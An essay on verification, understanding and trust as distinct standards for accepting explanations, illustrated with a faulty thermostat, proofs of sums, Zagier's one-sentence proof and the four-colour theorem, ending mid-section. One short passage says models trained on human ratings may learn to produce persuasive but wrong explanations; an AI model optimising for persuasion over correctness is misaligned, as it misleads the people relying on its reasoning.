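# Verifying, understanding and trusting as distinct standards for accepting AI explanations

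## Three questions to ask of an explanation

Verification, understanding and trust are three different standards for accepting an explanation. Verifying an explanation means checking that its steps follow from one another. Understanding it means grasping how it works well enough to rebuild or adapt it. Trusting it means relying on it as a guide to the thing it explains, which is wise only if the explanation matches that thing. Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers drew most of these distinctions long before artificial intelligence (AI). But AI systems now write proofs and give reasons for their own answers, and researchers also try to explain the systems themselves. In all of this work, an explanation can easily meet one standard but not another. Here, "explanation" means any account of why something is so, including a mathematical proof or an argument that a machine is safe.

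A reader can turn the standards into questions: does the reasoning hold, do I grasp it, and is it about the real thing? A household thermostat is enough to show that the answers can differ. Suppose an installer argues as follows:

1. The room starts out colder than 24 degrees and warms only while the heating is on.
2. The thermostat keeps the heating off whenever its sensor reads 24 or more.
3. The sensor reads the temperature of the room.
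4. So the room never gets warmer than 24 degrees.

Line 4 follows from the other three, and the tenant can see why without any training. But the sensor on this wall reads 3 degrees low. The heating doesn't stop until the sensor reads 24, and by then the room is at 27, which is too hot.

*Verification* means checking that each step of an argument follows, as each step of the installer's argument does. A person or a machine can do this without understanding why the argument works.

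*Understanding* an explanation means grasping its content well enough to reconstruct its plan, adapt it, and say what would change if a part were different. The philosopher James Woodward stresses the last of these abilities. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues report his view that grasping a system means being able to answer "What if things had been different?" questions about it. They also imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One is a table of past measurements, and the other computes d = ½gt² and ignores air friction. The table might well score higher on a test, say 83 per cent against 76, but the formula does better by Woodward's standard because it gives answers for times that nobody measured. Accuracy is therefore different from understanding, though what it takes to understand a proof is a harder question.

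*Fit* is how well an explanation matches the real system or claim it is meant to explain. Understanding the installer's argument only partly helps a tenant judge its fit. The tenant can see that a bad sensor would ruin the argument, but must hang a second thermometer in the room to learn whether this sensor is bad.

Suppose the sensor has been repaired and a computer now runs the heating for the whole building. A program divides the possible combinations of weather, open windows and running boilers into ten million cases and writes a proof for each that no room goes above 24 degrees. A second program checks every line. The resulting certificate is valid and describes the building correctly, but nobody will ever read it. If the landlord wants to know the effect of moving a sensor next to a window, the certificate doesn't help, and the program has to start again.

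An explanation's reasoning can also fail when all its claims are true and easy to understand. In the single room, with the sensor now repaired, the caretaker explains that a working thermostat switches the heating off before the room passes 24 degrees, that the heating went off this morning before the room passed 24, and that the thermostat therefore works. Each claim is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a timer or a power cut would also have stopped the heating. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a similar argument, that John Paul II is a pope because every pope resides at the Vatican and he resides there. The entry also cautions that finding a flaw in an argument is no reason to reject its conclusion.

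### Is fit only soundness?

A logician may object that fit is an old idea under a new name. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a deductive argument as *valid* if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are actually true. The argument that toasters are time machines, because all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time machine, is valid but not sound. The installer's argument is also valid but not sound, since line 3 is false. The objection is right about that thermostat, because saying that the argument does not fit the room is the same as saying that it has a false premise.

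The objection is weaker when the question is *why* the room stays cool. The most influential twentieth-century account of scientific explanation was Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, on which an explanation is a sound argument with a law of nature among its essential premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out the standard counterexamples. One is an argument devised by the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Males who regularly take birth control pills do not get pregnant; John Jones is a male who regularly takes them; so John Jones does not get pregnant. The argument is sound but does not explain why he does not get pregnant, and Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". Another counterexample concerns a flagpole. One can derive its height from the length of its shadow and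 the angle of the sun, just as one can derive the shadow from the height, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is as tall as it is.

The same problem can arise with the thermostat. Suppose the sensor is accurate but the boiler is too weak to heat the room above 21 degrees. The installer's premises are now all true, the argument is sound, and the room does stay below 24. But the argument explains this by a mechanism that has never operated. A tenant who relied on it would wrongly predict that the room would overheat if someone removed the thermostat.

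Soundness also leaves open what the premises are about. The installer could recast the argument as a theorem about an *ideal* thermostat, one whose sensor always reads the temperature of the room. Line 3 then holds by definition, even if the actual sensor is faulty. Adding the premise that the device on this wall is an ideal thermostat would make one of the premises false again, but further derivation would not reveal that. Fetzer made this point about software in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that deductive proof applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs, which are causal models of those structures.

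Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, apply Fetzer's argument to mathematics, where the "real thing" is a question as mathematicians mean it. Before a machine can check that a formal statement S captures an informal question Q, someone must write Q formally, as S′. This raises the same question again, now about whether S′ captures Q. On their view, the regress stops only where a person judges that some formal object means some informal thing. That seems right for proof, but the judgement can still draw on evidence. Examples, tests and measurements can all bear on whether S captures Q, much as the second thermometer bears on line 3.

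Fit also comes in degrees, whereas soundness is all or nothing. A radiator gives off some heat after the boiler stops, which might bring the room to 24.3 degrees and make line 1 strictly false. The installer's account would still fit well enough for a tenant who wants to sleep, but it may not for a laboratory that stores samples. Philosophers disagree about how much falsehood is compatible with understanding. As Chen and colleagues describe the dispute, one side points to frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents as fictions that help people understand, and the other replies that the false part is never what helps. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, takes the tolerant side for machine learning and holds that simplified models of an opaque system can give people access to facts about it that they could not reach otherwise.

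One could still add each of these points to the argument as an extra premise ("and it is the thermostat that stops the heating", "to within half a degree"), and soundness would then cover most of what fit covers. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how to classify these points. A separate word is still useful because rereading the argument, however carefully, provides no evidence about those premises.

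Engineers use a similar pair of terms. NASA tells its engineers to *verify* a product by showing that it meets each requirement, or "shall" statement, and to *validate* it by showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Quality Improvement Consultants, citing a 1984 article by B. W. Boehm, offer the mnemonic "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. If the requirement is that the thermostat shall cut the heating when its sensor reads 24, the faulty device passes verification but fails validation. This distinction is similar to the one between verification and fit, but not identical to it. Engineers count tests and inspections as verification, so if the requirement had been "the room shall not exceed 24 degrees", an ordinary verification test would have caught the fault. The computer scientist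 Donald Knuth separated proof from test more sharply when he warned about a piece of code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." *When Formal Systems Kill* (Abramson and Pike, 2011) uses the warning as an epigraph.

For computer simulations, verification asks whether the output approximates the true solutions of the model's equations, and validation asks whether the model represents its target well enough for the purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* reports the philosopher Eric Winsberg's objection that the two cannot always be done separately, since modellers sometimes choose equations partly because they cancel errors that the computation introduces. This is a serious problem for a climate model, but it matters less for a proof, because a checker can verify the steps without observing the world. Neither verification nor validation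 tests understanding, so a product can pass both while nobody knows why it works.

### Trust and deference

*Trust* here means accepting an explanation as a guide to the real system. It is warranted when there is good evidence that the explanation fits the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives a useful test, although it concerns trust in an AI model rather than in an explanation. Under that test, trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that tampering with the model's ability to do what the user counts on would change how much the user trusts it. If the sensor drifted by ten degrees, a tenant who watches a second thermometer would lose confidence, while one whose confidence comes from rereading the installer's argument would stay just as confident.

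*Trust in AI* (2022) states in its subtitle that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that interacting with the system as a black box is both. A month of thermometer readings would give a tenant good reason to trust that the room will stay cool, but not to trust the installer's explanation of why. In the case of the feeble boiler, the readings stay low all month even though the installer's explanation of them is wrong.

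In everyday speech, "trust" covers more. Páez points out that trust in an AI system involves a decision to act, and depends on a person's interests, resources and appetite for risk as well as on evidence. People also mostly speak of trusting a speaker. In an example from Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods* (2025), a competent, honest and well-disposed doctor tells a patient that vaccines are safe. The patient believes it, and seems to give up on understanding why. The piece goes on to argue that trust and understanding are compatible, since people also take from others the theories and models they use to understand things. The patient's response is better called *deference*, which means accepting a result on the authority of a person, a community or a machine without checking it oneself.

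Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, defends deference using a case with two people. A has evidence for a claim, p. B has none, but has good grounds for thinking that A's belief in p is well supported. Those grounds are not themselves evidence for p, since the case for p gets no stronger when B finds out about A, and a chain of such appeals supports p only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig still holds that B is rational to defer, even if B could never follow A's reasons, because a person who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder beliefs. The main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, the team then measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate the 47 they were after, and many of the authors could not have said how a given number in the article was produced.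 Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously" or the community knows them and no single member does.

Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or lying, and says the layperson should suspend judgement, if possible, when the best experts disagree. The thermostat example suggests another limit on deference. An installer who has checked the argument but never tested the sensor is an authority only on whether line 4 follows. Before deferring, a layperson needs to ask which question the expert has evidence about.

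Physicists ran into the limits of deference with John Imbrie's proof that certain disordered chains of quantum spins exhibit many-body localization, a failure to reach thermal equilibrium. Scardicchio and Sondhi (2026), in *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport*, recount that the proof, which rests on one unproved assumption, carried considerable authority while other evidence pointed the same way. In 2019, new numerical work challenged the phenomenon itself. The proof did not settle the matter, partly because most physicists in the field could not follow its techniques, and partly because, in Scardicchio and Sondhi's impression, the field's confidence had never rested on several independent line-by-line checks. For a later, more limited proof by De Roeck and colleagues, Scardicchio and Sondhi directly computed the central quantity, the probability that a chain stays free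 of resonances, for chains of up to 32 spins. At the weakest couplings they tried, the probability was six to seven orders of magnitude above the minimum that the proof guarantees. This is evidence that the mechanism in the proof is really there, although it verifies no step of the proof, and other physicists can repeat the computation without mastering the mathematics.

Philosophers dispute whether a machine can take A's place in Hardwig's formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think people can rely on simulations much as they rely on testimony, because warrant passes down from the experts who built them. Symons and Alvarado reply that simulations, unlike computer-assisted proofs, include assumptions that only observation could support. By that reasoning, accepting the ten-million-case certificate is easier to justify than relying on a simulation. The engineer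 who accepts the certificate has not read it but has evidence that the checking program works. That evidence covers the certificate's steps but not the sensors.

### Explanations from AI systems

Explanations that AI systems produce can be longer than anyone can read. The formal proofs that the AI company OpenAI released for ten mathematical results in August 2026 come to 20.6 megabytes by Kallel and El Louadi's count. The length matters because of how verification and understanding used to travel together. While human reading was the only way to confirm a result, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) observes, understanding came as a by-product of checking, and an exact checker confirms without it. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) has a case in point, OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. People can have every reason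 to trust the certificate, the essay argues, and still lack an illuminating account of the mechanism. (To "trust the certificate" there is to be confident of its verification, which is a narrower thing than trust as defined above.)

Training can also make explanations more convincing. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters reward answers that persuade them. Both correct reasoning and fluent nonsense often persuade people, and the ratings alone do not distinguish the two. Similarly, an installer paid only according to how satisfied the tenant was with the explanation would have little reason to test the sensor.

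Explanations of AI systems themselves can't be checked against a blueprint, because nobody designed the systems line by line. A thermostat has a wiring diagram, and its maker knows what each part is for. In a neural network, training sets the numerical weights that determine the output, and Páez argues that examining all of them, along with the network's structure and its training data, will not make a specific decision intelligible. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Mike Winer, a theoretical physicist who left academic research for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. He hopes that explaining why a model predicts well will show whether it does so "for the right reasons". As in the case of the feeble boiler, a model can pass every test while the accepted explanation of its success describes a mechanism that plays no part in it. Taking the thermostat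 off the tenant's wall would expose the mistake within a day, but a similar test on a neural network requires someone to first find the part that the explanation describes.

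## What makes a proof explain

The installer's argument has four lines, and anyone who checks them also sees how it works. With a longer proof, a reader can check every line and still not see why it works. In 1908 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof means checking that each step follows "the rules of the game". He wrote that for some people it does, but that almost everyone wants to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. Such readers do not think they have understood a proof as long as its steps seem "engendered by caprice". Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who published under one invented name, similarly wrote in 1950 that to understand a proof, a reader must also look for the ideas that led to its chain of deductions rather than any other.

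In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris build a theory on these two remarks, which are about readers. Other philosophers have asked about the proofs themselves. They call a proof *explanatory* if it shows why its theorem holds, rather than only that it holds. A theory of explanatory proofs doesn't automatically supply a theory of readers' understanding, or the reverse, since a reader can fail to understand even a very good explanation.

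### Two proofs of one sum

The sum of the first *n* whole numbers is n(n + 1)/2, so the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. One proof uses *induction*, which means proving a claim for the number 1 and then proving that whenever it holds for a number it also holds for the next:

- For n = 1, the sum is 1, and 1 × 2/2 = 1.
- Suppose that 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2. Adding k + 1 to both sides gives k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1), which equals (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. That is the formula with k + 1 in place of k.
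- So the formula holds for 1, therefore for 2, therefore for 3, and so on.

The other proof pairs the numbers off. Write the sum S twice, once forwards and once backwards:

S = 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) + n

S = n + (n − 1) + … + 2 + 1

Each column adds up to n + 1, and there are n columns. So 2S = n(n + 1), and halving gives the formula.

Both proofs are valid and about equally short, but the inductive proof needs the formula at the start, so it doesn't show how someone could find it. The pairing proof shows where each part of the formula comes from: there are n columns, each column adds up to n + 1, and the total is halved because it counts the sum twice.

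The pairing proof is also easy to adapt. For the first n odd numbers, 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1), each column adds up to 2n, so the sum is n². A reader can also see why the method fails for the squares 1 + 4 + 9, where the columns add up to 10, 8 and 10, so there is no common total to multiply. Induction easily proves the formula for squares, n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, once someone supplies it. Induction applies more widely, and perhaps for that reason a reader learns less from it about this particular sum.

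### Zagier's sentence

A theorem that goes back to Fermat in 1640 concerns primes that are one more than a multiple of 4, such as 13, 17 and 29. Every one of them is a sum of two squares: 13 = 9 + 4, 17 = 16 + 1, 29 = 25 + 4. In 1990 Zagier, in *A One-Sentence Proof*, fitted a proof into a single sentence. Unpacked, it goes like this:

1. Let p = 4k + 1 be a prime. Let S be the set of all triples (x, y, z) of positive whole numbers for which x² + 4yz = p. There are only finitely many of them.
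2. Consider the *swap*, which exchanges y and z. If a triple stays put under the swap, then y = z, so p = x² + 4y² = x² + (2y)², a sum of two squares. It is therefore enough to find one triple that stays put.
3. The swap is an *involution*, which means that doing it twice undoes it. So it sorts all the triples that it moves into pairs. If S has an odd number of members, at least one of them must stay put.
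4. To show that S has an odd number of members, use a different involution, which sends (x, y, z) to
   - (x + 2z, z, y − x − z) if x < y − z;
   - (2y − x, y, x − y + z) if y − z < x < 2y;
   - (x − 2y, x − y + z, y) if x > 2y.
5. Only the triple (1, 1, k) stays put under this map. All the others form pairs, so S has an odd number of members.

For p = 13, S has three members: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The three-line map leaves (1, 1, 3) unchanged and exchanges the other two. The swap exchanges (1, 1, 3) with (1, 3, 1) and leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged, which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

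Checking all this takes only school algebra. In step 5, for example, the top and bottom lines of the map change x, so a triple can stay the same only under the middle line, and only if x = y. Then p = x² + 4xz = x(x + 4z), and since p is prime, x must be 1 and z must be k.

Readers who have checked Zagier's proof still find it baffling. The blog post *happy st patricks day and sum of squares* (2009) remarks that it clearly works when you read it carefully, "but if you look away it seems magical". *Windmills of the minds* (2021), which turns the proof into an algorithm for finding the two squares, mentions that the three-line map has been called "black magic". A machine check of the steps doesn't remove the mystery, but a picture helps, and *Formal verification of Zagier's one-sentence proof* (2021) includes one alongside the check.

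The picture represents each triple as a windmill made of a square of side x with four y-by-z rectangles around it as sails, with a total area of p. For p = 13, the triple (3, 1, 1) is a 3-by-3 square with one small square sticking out from each side. The triple (1, 3, 1) is a small square with four long sails wrapped around it. The two windmills have the same outline. The three-line map exchanges windmills that share an outline, and (1, 1, k), a thin cross, is the only windmill whose outline no other windmill shares. The picture changes no step of the proof, but with it the algebra in step 4 no longer looks arbitrary.

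### Four accounts of explanatory proof

Mark Steiner's account, from 1978, is the oldest of the current ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) summarises it, an explanatory proof depends on a *characterising property*, one that singles out its subject from the other members of some family. Changing the property while keeping the idea of the proof should produce new theorems. The pairing proof fits this account well. Its numbers go up by 1 each time, and making them go up by 2 gives the theorem about odd numbers. Steiner thought that inductive proofs usually fail the test, because the new theorem must already be stated before the inductive step can begin.

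Lange (2016) points out exceptions in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*. For example, an inductive proof that the product of any three consecutive numbers is divisible by 6 adapts at once to four numbers and 24. Zagier's proof raises a different difficulty. If p = 4k + 3, S is empty, because x² + 4yz never leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4, so the proof stops there and yields no neighbouring theorem. The windmill version is much less baffling but stops at the same place, so adaptability does not distinguish it from Zagier's version. Steiner also left "family" undefined, so a defender could look for a family in which the proof does adapt.

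In Philip Kitcher's account, from the 1980s, whether an argument explains depends on its place in a whole body of knowledge. An ideal scientific community would look for the fewest argument patterns that yield the most conclusions, with the patterns strict enough that not just any argument fits them. An argument explains if its pattern is in that set. Induction should do well by this standard, since one pattern proves a great many theorems, while pairing covers sums with constant steps and not much else. Kitcher could reply that "use induction" is too loose to be a strict pattern. But Lange has a related worry about brute-force calculation, which applies almost everywhere and seldom explains anything. For instance, one can prove many theorems of geometry by giving every point coordinates and working through the algebra.

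The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu tested Kitcher's model on three methods from real algebraic geometry, and that the model's rankings contradicted judgements from mathematical practice. Kitcher did not intend the model to sort individual proofs, though. Joachim Frans has since defended the idea that proofs can contribute to unified understanding. His examples include the sum of the first n numbers.

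Lange's own proposal starts from what strikes people about a theorem. Suppose a machine picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, with no part of the range favoured, and someone makes a coin whose chance of landing heads is that number, then tosses it 2,000 times. The chance of exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2,001, and so is the chance of 3 heads, or of none. A page of calculus proves this, with nearly everything cancelling at the end, but the mathematician Paul Zeitz complained that such a proof sheds "no real light" on the answer.

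Zeitz preferred another argument. Suppose the same machine picks 2,000 more numbers, one for each toss, and a toss counts as heads if its number is smaller than the coin's. The number of heads then gives the coin's place in the ranking of all 2,001 numbers. The machine picks them all in the same way, so the coin's number is equally likely to take any place. The result is striking because every number of heads is equally likely, and this proof traces that evenness to how the numbers are picked.

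For Lange, a proof often explains a theorem by deriving a striking feature of the result, such as its symmetry, its simplicity or its coverage of many cases, from a similar feature of the problem. If nothing about the result stands out, as with the fact that the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 is 4, there is nothing to explain beyond the proof.

The sum of the first n numbers shows how a proof can itself make a feature stand out. One proof pairs the numbers, treating even and odd n separately. If n is even, there are n/2 pairs, each adding up to n + 1. If n is odd, there are (n − 1)/2 such pairs and a middle number, (n + 1)/2, left over. Both cases simplify to n(n + 1)/2, and it looks like luck that they agree. Writing the sum forwards and backwards shows that the numbers balance around (n + 1)/2, whether or not it is one of them, so the agreement no longer looks like luck.

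Lange's account is harder to apply to Zagier's proof. If the striking thing about Fermat's theorem is that it covers every prime of the form 4k + 1, then the proof explains it, because it handles all of those primes in the same way. But if the theorem's simplicity is what stands out, the proof may not explain it, because the three-line map looks like the sort of clever manipulation that leaves people asking where a simple result came from. Lange accepts that different proofs are explanatory in different contexts, so the account is consistent, but two people could agree on all of it and still disagree about this proof.

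In 2010 Lange had also argued that inductive proofs do not explain at all. The argument is easiest to follow with the sum:

1. Ordinary induction starts at 1 and works up. If the proof explains, then the formula's holding for 1 is part of why it holds for 5.
2. One could equally start at 5, by checking that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 = 5 × 6/2, and then work up by adding and down by subtracting. If that proof explains, the formula's holding for 5 is part of why it holds for 1.
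3. The two proofs seem equally good as explanations, so either both explain or neither does.
4. If both do, the case of 1 helps to explain the case of 5 and the other way round. Explanations don't run in circles, so neither proof explains.

Alan Baker rejected the third step and denied that the two proofs are on a par. That seems right to me in one respect, because the natural numbers start at 1 and adding 1 repeatedly reaches all the others, so starting at 5 is less direct.

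Miguel Hoeltje and colleagues disputed the unstated assumption that a general truth explains its instances. Lange took a milder view in 2016 in any case. He held that when a theorem is striking because it covers every number, an inductive proof falls short only because it handles the first number separately, and it keeps "some measure of explanatory significance".

In 2019, Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos proposed counting a proof as explanatory if it produces understanding, rather than defining explanation first and hoping that understanding follows. They use a standard psychological model of memory to say when a proof is likely to do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, a good proof draws attention to the part that matters, helps the reader organise old and new information into a coherent scheme, and avoids overloading working memory. The two rows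 of the pairing proof do all of this. Zagier's three-line map gives a reader no way to organise it, which fits the blogger's remark about looking away, but the windmills provide one. Of the four accounts, this one handles the examples best. But it depends on a theory of what understanding is, and its predictions concern human memory, so they may not apply to a machine.

### Rebuilding the plan

Hamami and Morris offer such a theory for proofs. On their account, understanding a proof means rebuilding the plan behind it, through reasoning one could have done oneself. They take their notion of a plan from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A person who intends to build a house must break that intention down into narrower ones, such as digging the foundations, and then break those down in turn. The plan of a proof is a tree of intentions with the theorem at the top. Each intention is either *to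 show* something, which needs breaking down further, or *to infer* something, which the prover can do in one step.

Their worked example is a proof that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. If n is even, then n = 2k for some k, and n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 3k). If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1, and n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Either way the result is twice a whole number. The plan, slightly condensed, looks like this:

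- To show: n² + 3n is even for every whole number n.
  - To show: it is even when n is even.
    - To infer: n = 2k.
    - To infer: n² + 3n = (2k)² + 3(2k) = 2(2k² + 3k), which is even.
  - To show: it is even when n is odd.
    - To infer: n = 2k + 1.
    - To infer: n² + 3n = (2k + 1)² + 3(2k + 1) = 2(2k² + 5k + 2), which is even.
  - To infer: it is even for every whole number n.

Rebuilding this plan has two parts. In the *tracking* part, the reader works out the tree, which shows the intention each line of the proof serves and where one intention was broken down into several. In the *rationality* part, the reader finds a reason for each decision to break down an intention in that way. The main decision here is to treat even and odd numbers separately, which is a standard method for claims about all whole numbers. A reader who has never met the method could draw the whole tree and still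 not understand why the proof begins that way.

Verification needs neither part, because a checker only has to take the lines in order and test whether each follows from earlier ones. The checker also reaches the final inference last, although it belongs to the first decision in the plan.

The tree has the advantage of showing where understanding fails. Hamami and Morris illustrate this with James McKay's 1959 proof of a theorem about finite groups, which are finite sets with an operation like multiplication in which every element has an inverse. The theorem states that if a prime p divides the number of elements, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. McKay's proof starts by collecting all lists of p elements whose product is 1 and treating two lists as equivalent if one is a rotation of the other. It then counts the lists in two ways. A reader can easily check all of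 this but can't learn from the proof why anyone would think of those lists.

Trying p = 2 first solves this problem. In the multiplication table of a group with an even number of elements, 1 appears exactly once in each row, so it appears an even number of times. Away from the diagonal, its appearances come in mirror-image pairs, because if ab = 1 then ba = 1. So an even number of them lie on the diagonal, and these correspond to the solutions of x² = 1. For a general prime p, McKay's lists of p elements replace the pairs (a, b), and rotations replace mirror images. McKay included this remark in the introduction to the proof.

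The same diagnosis works on Zagier's proof. The tree is short, since finding a triple that the swap leaves unchanged reduces to showing that S has an odd number of members, which in turn reduces to finding another involution that leaves exactly one triple unchanged. Even the choice of S can be reconstructed. An odd prime that is a sum of two squares has the form x² + 4y², and replacing y² with yz gives a larger set with an obvious symmetry. The rationality part breaks down only at the three-line map, where the windmills help. The history only partly explains what would make a person draw windmills. According to *Windmills of the minds*, Zagier condensed a proof that Roger Heath-Brown published in 1984, and Heath-Brown drew on Joseph Liouville's work.

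Some proofs owe a lot to luck, and a language model may not plan in anything like Bratman's sense, so there may be no plan for the reader to recover. Hamami and Morris answer that readers proceed *as if* a rational planner had written the proof, and that they understand it if they can construct a plan that works. Readers can even understand a proof better than its author did, as later mathematicians did with some of Euler's and Gauss's proofs once group theory was available. This answer seems right, but it implies that a reader's plan for a machine-written proof may be an excellent guide to the proof without revealing anything about how the machine found it.

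### Understanding as a set of abilities

The logician Jeremy Avigad analyses understanding in terms of what a person can do. In 2008 he listed eleven abilities that people commonly have in mind when they say someone understands a proof. They include giving an outline, separating the key points from the routine ones, explaining why a step is natural, saying where the proof needs each hypothesis, and finding a generalisation. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) extends this approach to students, research communities, symbolic algorithms and neural networks. On this view, a theory of understanding should describe the abilities and leave psychology and computer science to find out how brains or programs produce them.

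One of the paper's examples is a close relative of Fermat's theorem. If two numbers are sums of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 × 13 = 65 = 8² + 1². School algebra proves this, because (a² + b²)(c² + d²) equals (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)², but Avigad thinks this proof leaves the result mysterious. Another proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Each has a *norm*, a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. A sum of two squares is a norm, so the theorem follows immediately. A reader who learns this proof also learns a method that number theorists use in many other number systems.

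Hamami and Morris regard the two approaches as compatible because theirs describes how a reader comes to understand a proof and Avigad's describes what the reader can do afterwards. They trace five of Avigad's eleven abilities to planning, four to general mathematical skill and two to verification. One of those two is the ability to generalise a proof, which seems misplaced, since checking the sum by induction gave no hint of the theorem about odd numbers, whereas the plan of the pairing proof led directly to it. They also do not require a reader to say what would happen if part of the proof were different, although they expect that an expert usually could. Avigad's list is the better guide to that ability, which the philosopher Stephen Grimm counts as part of grasping any structure.

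### Do proofs explain at all?

Michael Resnik and David Kushner doubted in 1987 that any proof is explanatory in itself. As Lange presents their view, to call a proof explanatory is only to say that it is the kind of proof some audience wants. The reply uses the keys 1 to 9 on a pocket calculator. Typing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards gives a six-digit number, such as 123321. All sixteen such numbers are divisible by 37. Somebody might want to see all sixteen divisions, but doing them makes the pattern more puzzling. The fact that the three digits always have the form a, a + d, a + 2d removes the puzzle, because the number then equals 1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37.

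This is a good reply to the claim that any proof an audience wants will count as an explanation. It is less good against a more careful sceptic, who could say that people here specifically want to stop being puzzled, and that different people are puzzled by different things. Lange already concedes much of this, because his account relies on what strikes people.

Mark Zelcer argued in 2013 that "explanation", as philosophers use the word for science, does not apply to mathematics. His view is plausible partly because scientific explanations often run from causes to effects, and nothing in mathematics causes anything. Lange looks for a substitute for this causal order in the priority of axioms over theorems and in the division of a problem into a set-up and a result, though he admits that people impose the second division on the mathematics.

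The idea that some proofs explain and others don't has a long history in discussions of mathematics, which counts against the suspicion that philosophers imported it wholesale from science. Aristotle distinguished demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, and thought that mathematics contained both. In 1662 the *Port-Royal Logic* objected that proofs by contradiction force people to agree without enlightening them. The mathematician Gale at first denied any difference between explanatory and other proofs, but later gave up that view. None of this proves that all explanatory proofs share a single property, and the trouble each account has with Zagier's proof suggests that they may not.

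### A test for a reader or a machine

The sceptics doubt whether proofs explain, but their doubts don't settle what it takes for a reader to understand a proof. Whether or not Zagier's proof explains anything, some people who have checked it can do things with it that others can't. Steiner, Kitcher and Lange classify proofs rather than readers, so their accounts can't be used to tell these people apart. Hamami and Morris's tree is more useful because an examiner can ask about the decisions in it, but the examiner cannot observe whether someone reproduced a decision by their own reasoning. The abilities Avigad describes are observable, and the description applies to programs as well as people. The most practical test combines the two by choosing a decision in the tree and setting a task that only a person or program that grasps that decision is likely to manage.

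Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, apply three of Avigad's abilities to Zagier's proof. They argue that an AI system that represented only the proof's logical states and the permitted moves between them could confirm that the three-line map leaves exactly one triple unchanged. But they say it could not identify this as the crucial step, explain why S was a natural set to choose, or give the overall strategy. Their argument is about what such a representation contains. They did not run an experiment on a model, and they allow that AI systems might come to understand in some other way.

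Published commentaries on the proof answer all three of those examination questions, so a student or a language model could repeat the answers. A question that changes a hypothesis is harder to prepare for. Suppose the examiner replaces the prime p with 21, which is 4 × 5 + 1 but not prime, and asks what goes wrong. The proof uses primality to show that the three-line map leaves only one triple unchanged. Since 21 is both 1 × 21 and 3 × 7, the map now leaves two unchanged, (1, 1, 5) and (3, 3, 1). S has four members, an even number, so the swap may move them all. It does, and 21 is not a sum of two squares.

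A candidate could guess that answer from knowing which numbers are sums of two squares, so the examiner might then ask about 65. The three-line map also fixes two triples here, (1, 1, 16) and (5, 5, 2), so S again has an even number of members. The proof therefore fails for 65 as it does for 21, even though 65 = 8² + 1². A candidate who replies that the proof must work for 65 because 65 is a sum of two squares has not understood the proof.

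## Proofs no one can survey: the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Zagier's proof fits in a sentence, so a reader who doubts a step can go back and check it. Some proofs are far too long for that. A proof is *surveyable* if a person can take in and check the whole of it. The best-known proof that isn't surveyable is that of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border always differ. Francis Guthrie posed the problem in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken solved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

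### How the computer came in

Their solution repairs a mistaken proof that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Kempe's method, as Gonthier explains in *Formal Proof*, amounts to supposing that some maps need five colours and looking at one with as few regions as possible:

1. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three borders meet at each corner. By Euler's formula, corners minus borders plus regions equals 2. It follows that the average region has 6 − 12/F sides, where F is the number of regions, so some region has at most five.
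2. If that region has two or three neighbours, rub out one of its borders. The new map has fewer regions, so four colours suffice for it. Now put the border back. The neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the region, so the map did not need five colours after all.
3. If the region has four neighbours, merge it with two opposite ones that do not touch each other. Those two then share a colour, and again one colour is left over.
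4. If it has five neighbours, free a colour by swapping two colours throughout a connected patch of the map, then making another swap elsewhere.

Step 4 fails because one swap can scramble the patch that the next swap needs. Mathematicians took about ten years to notice.

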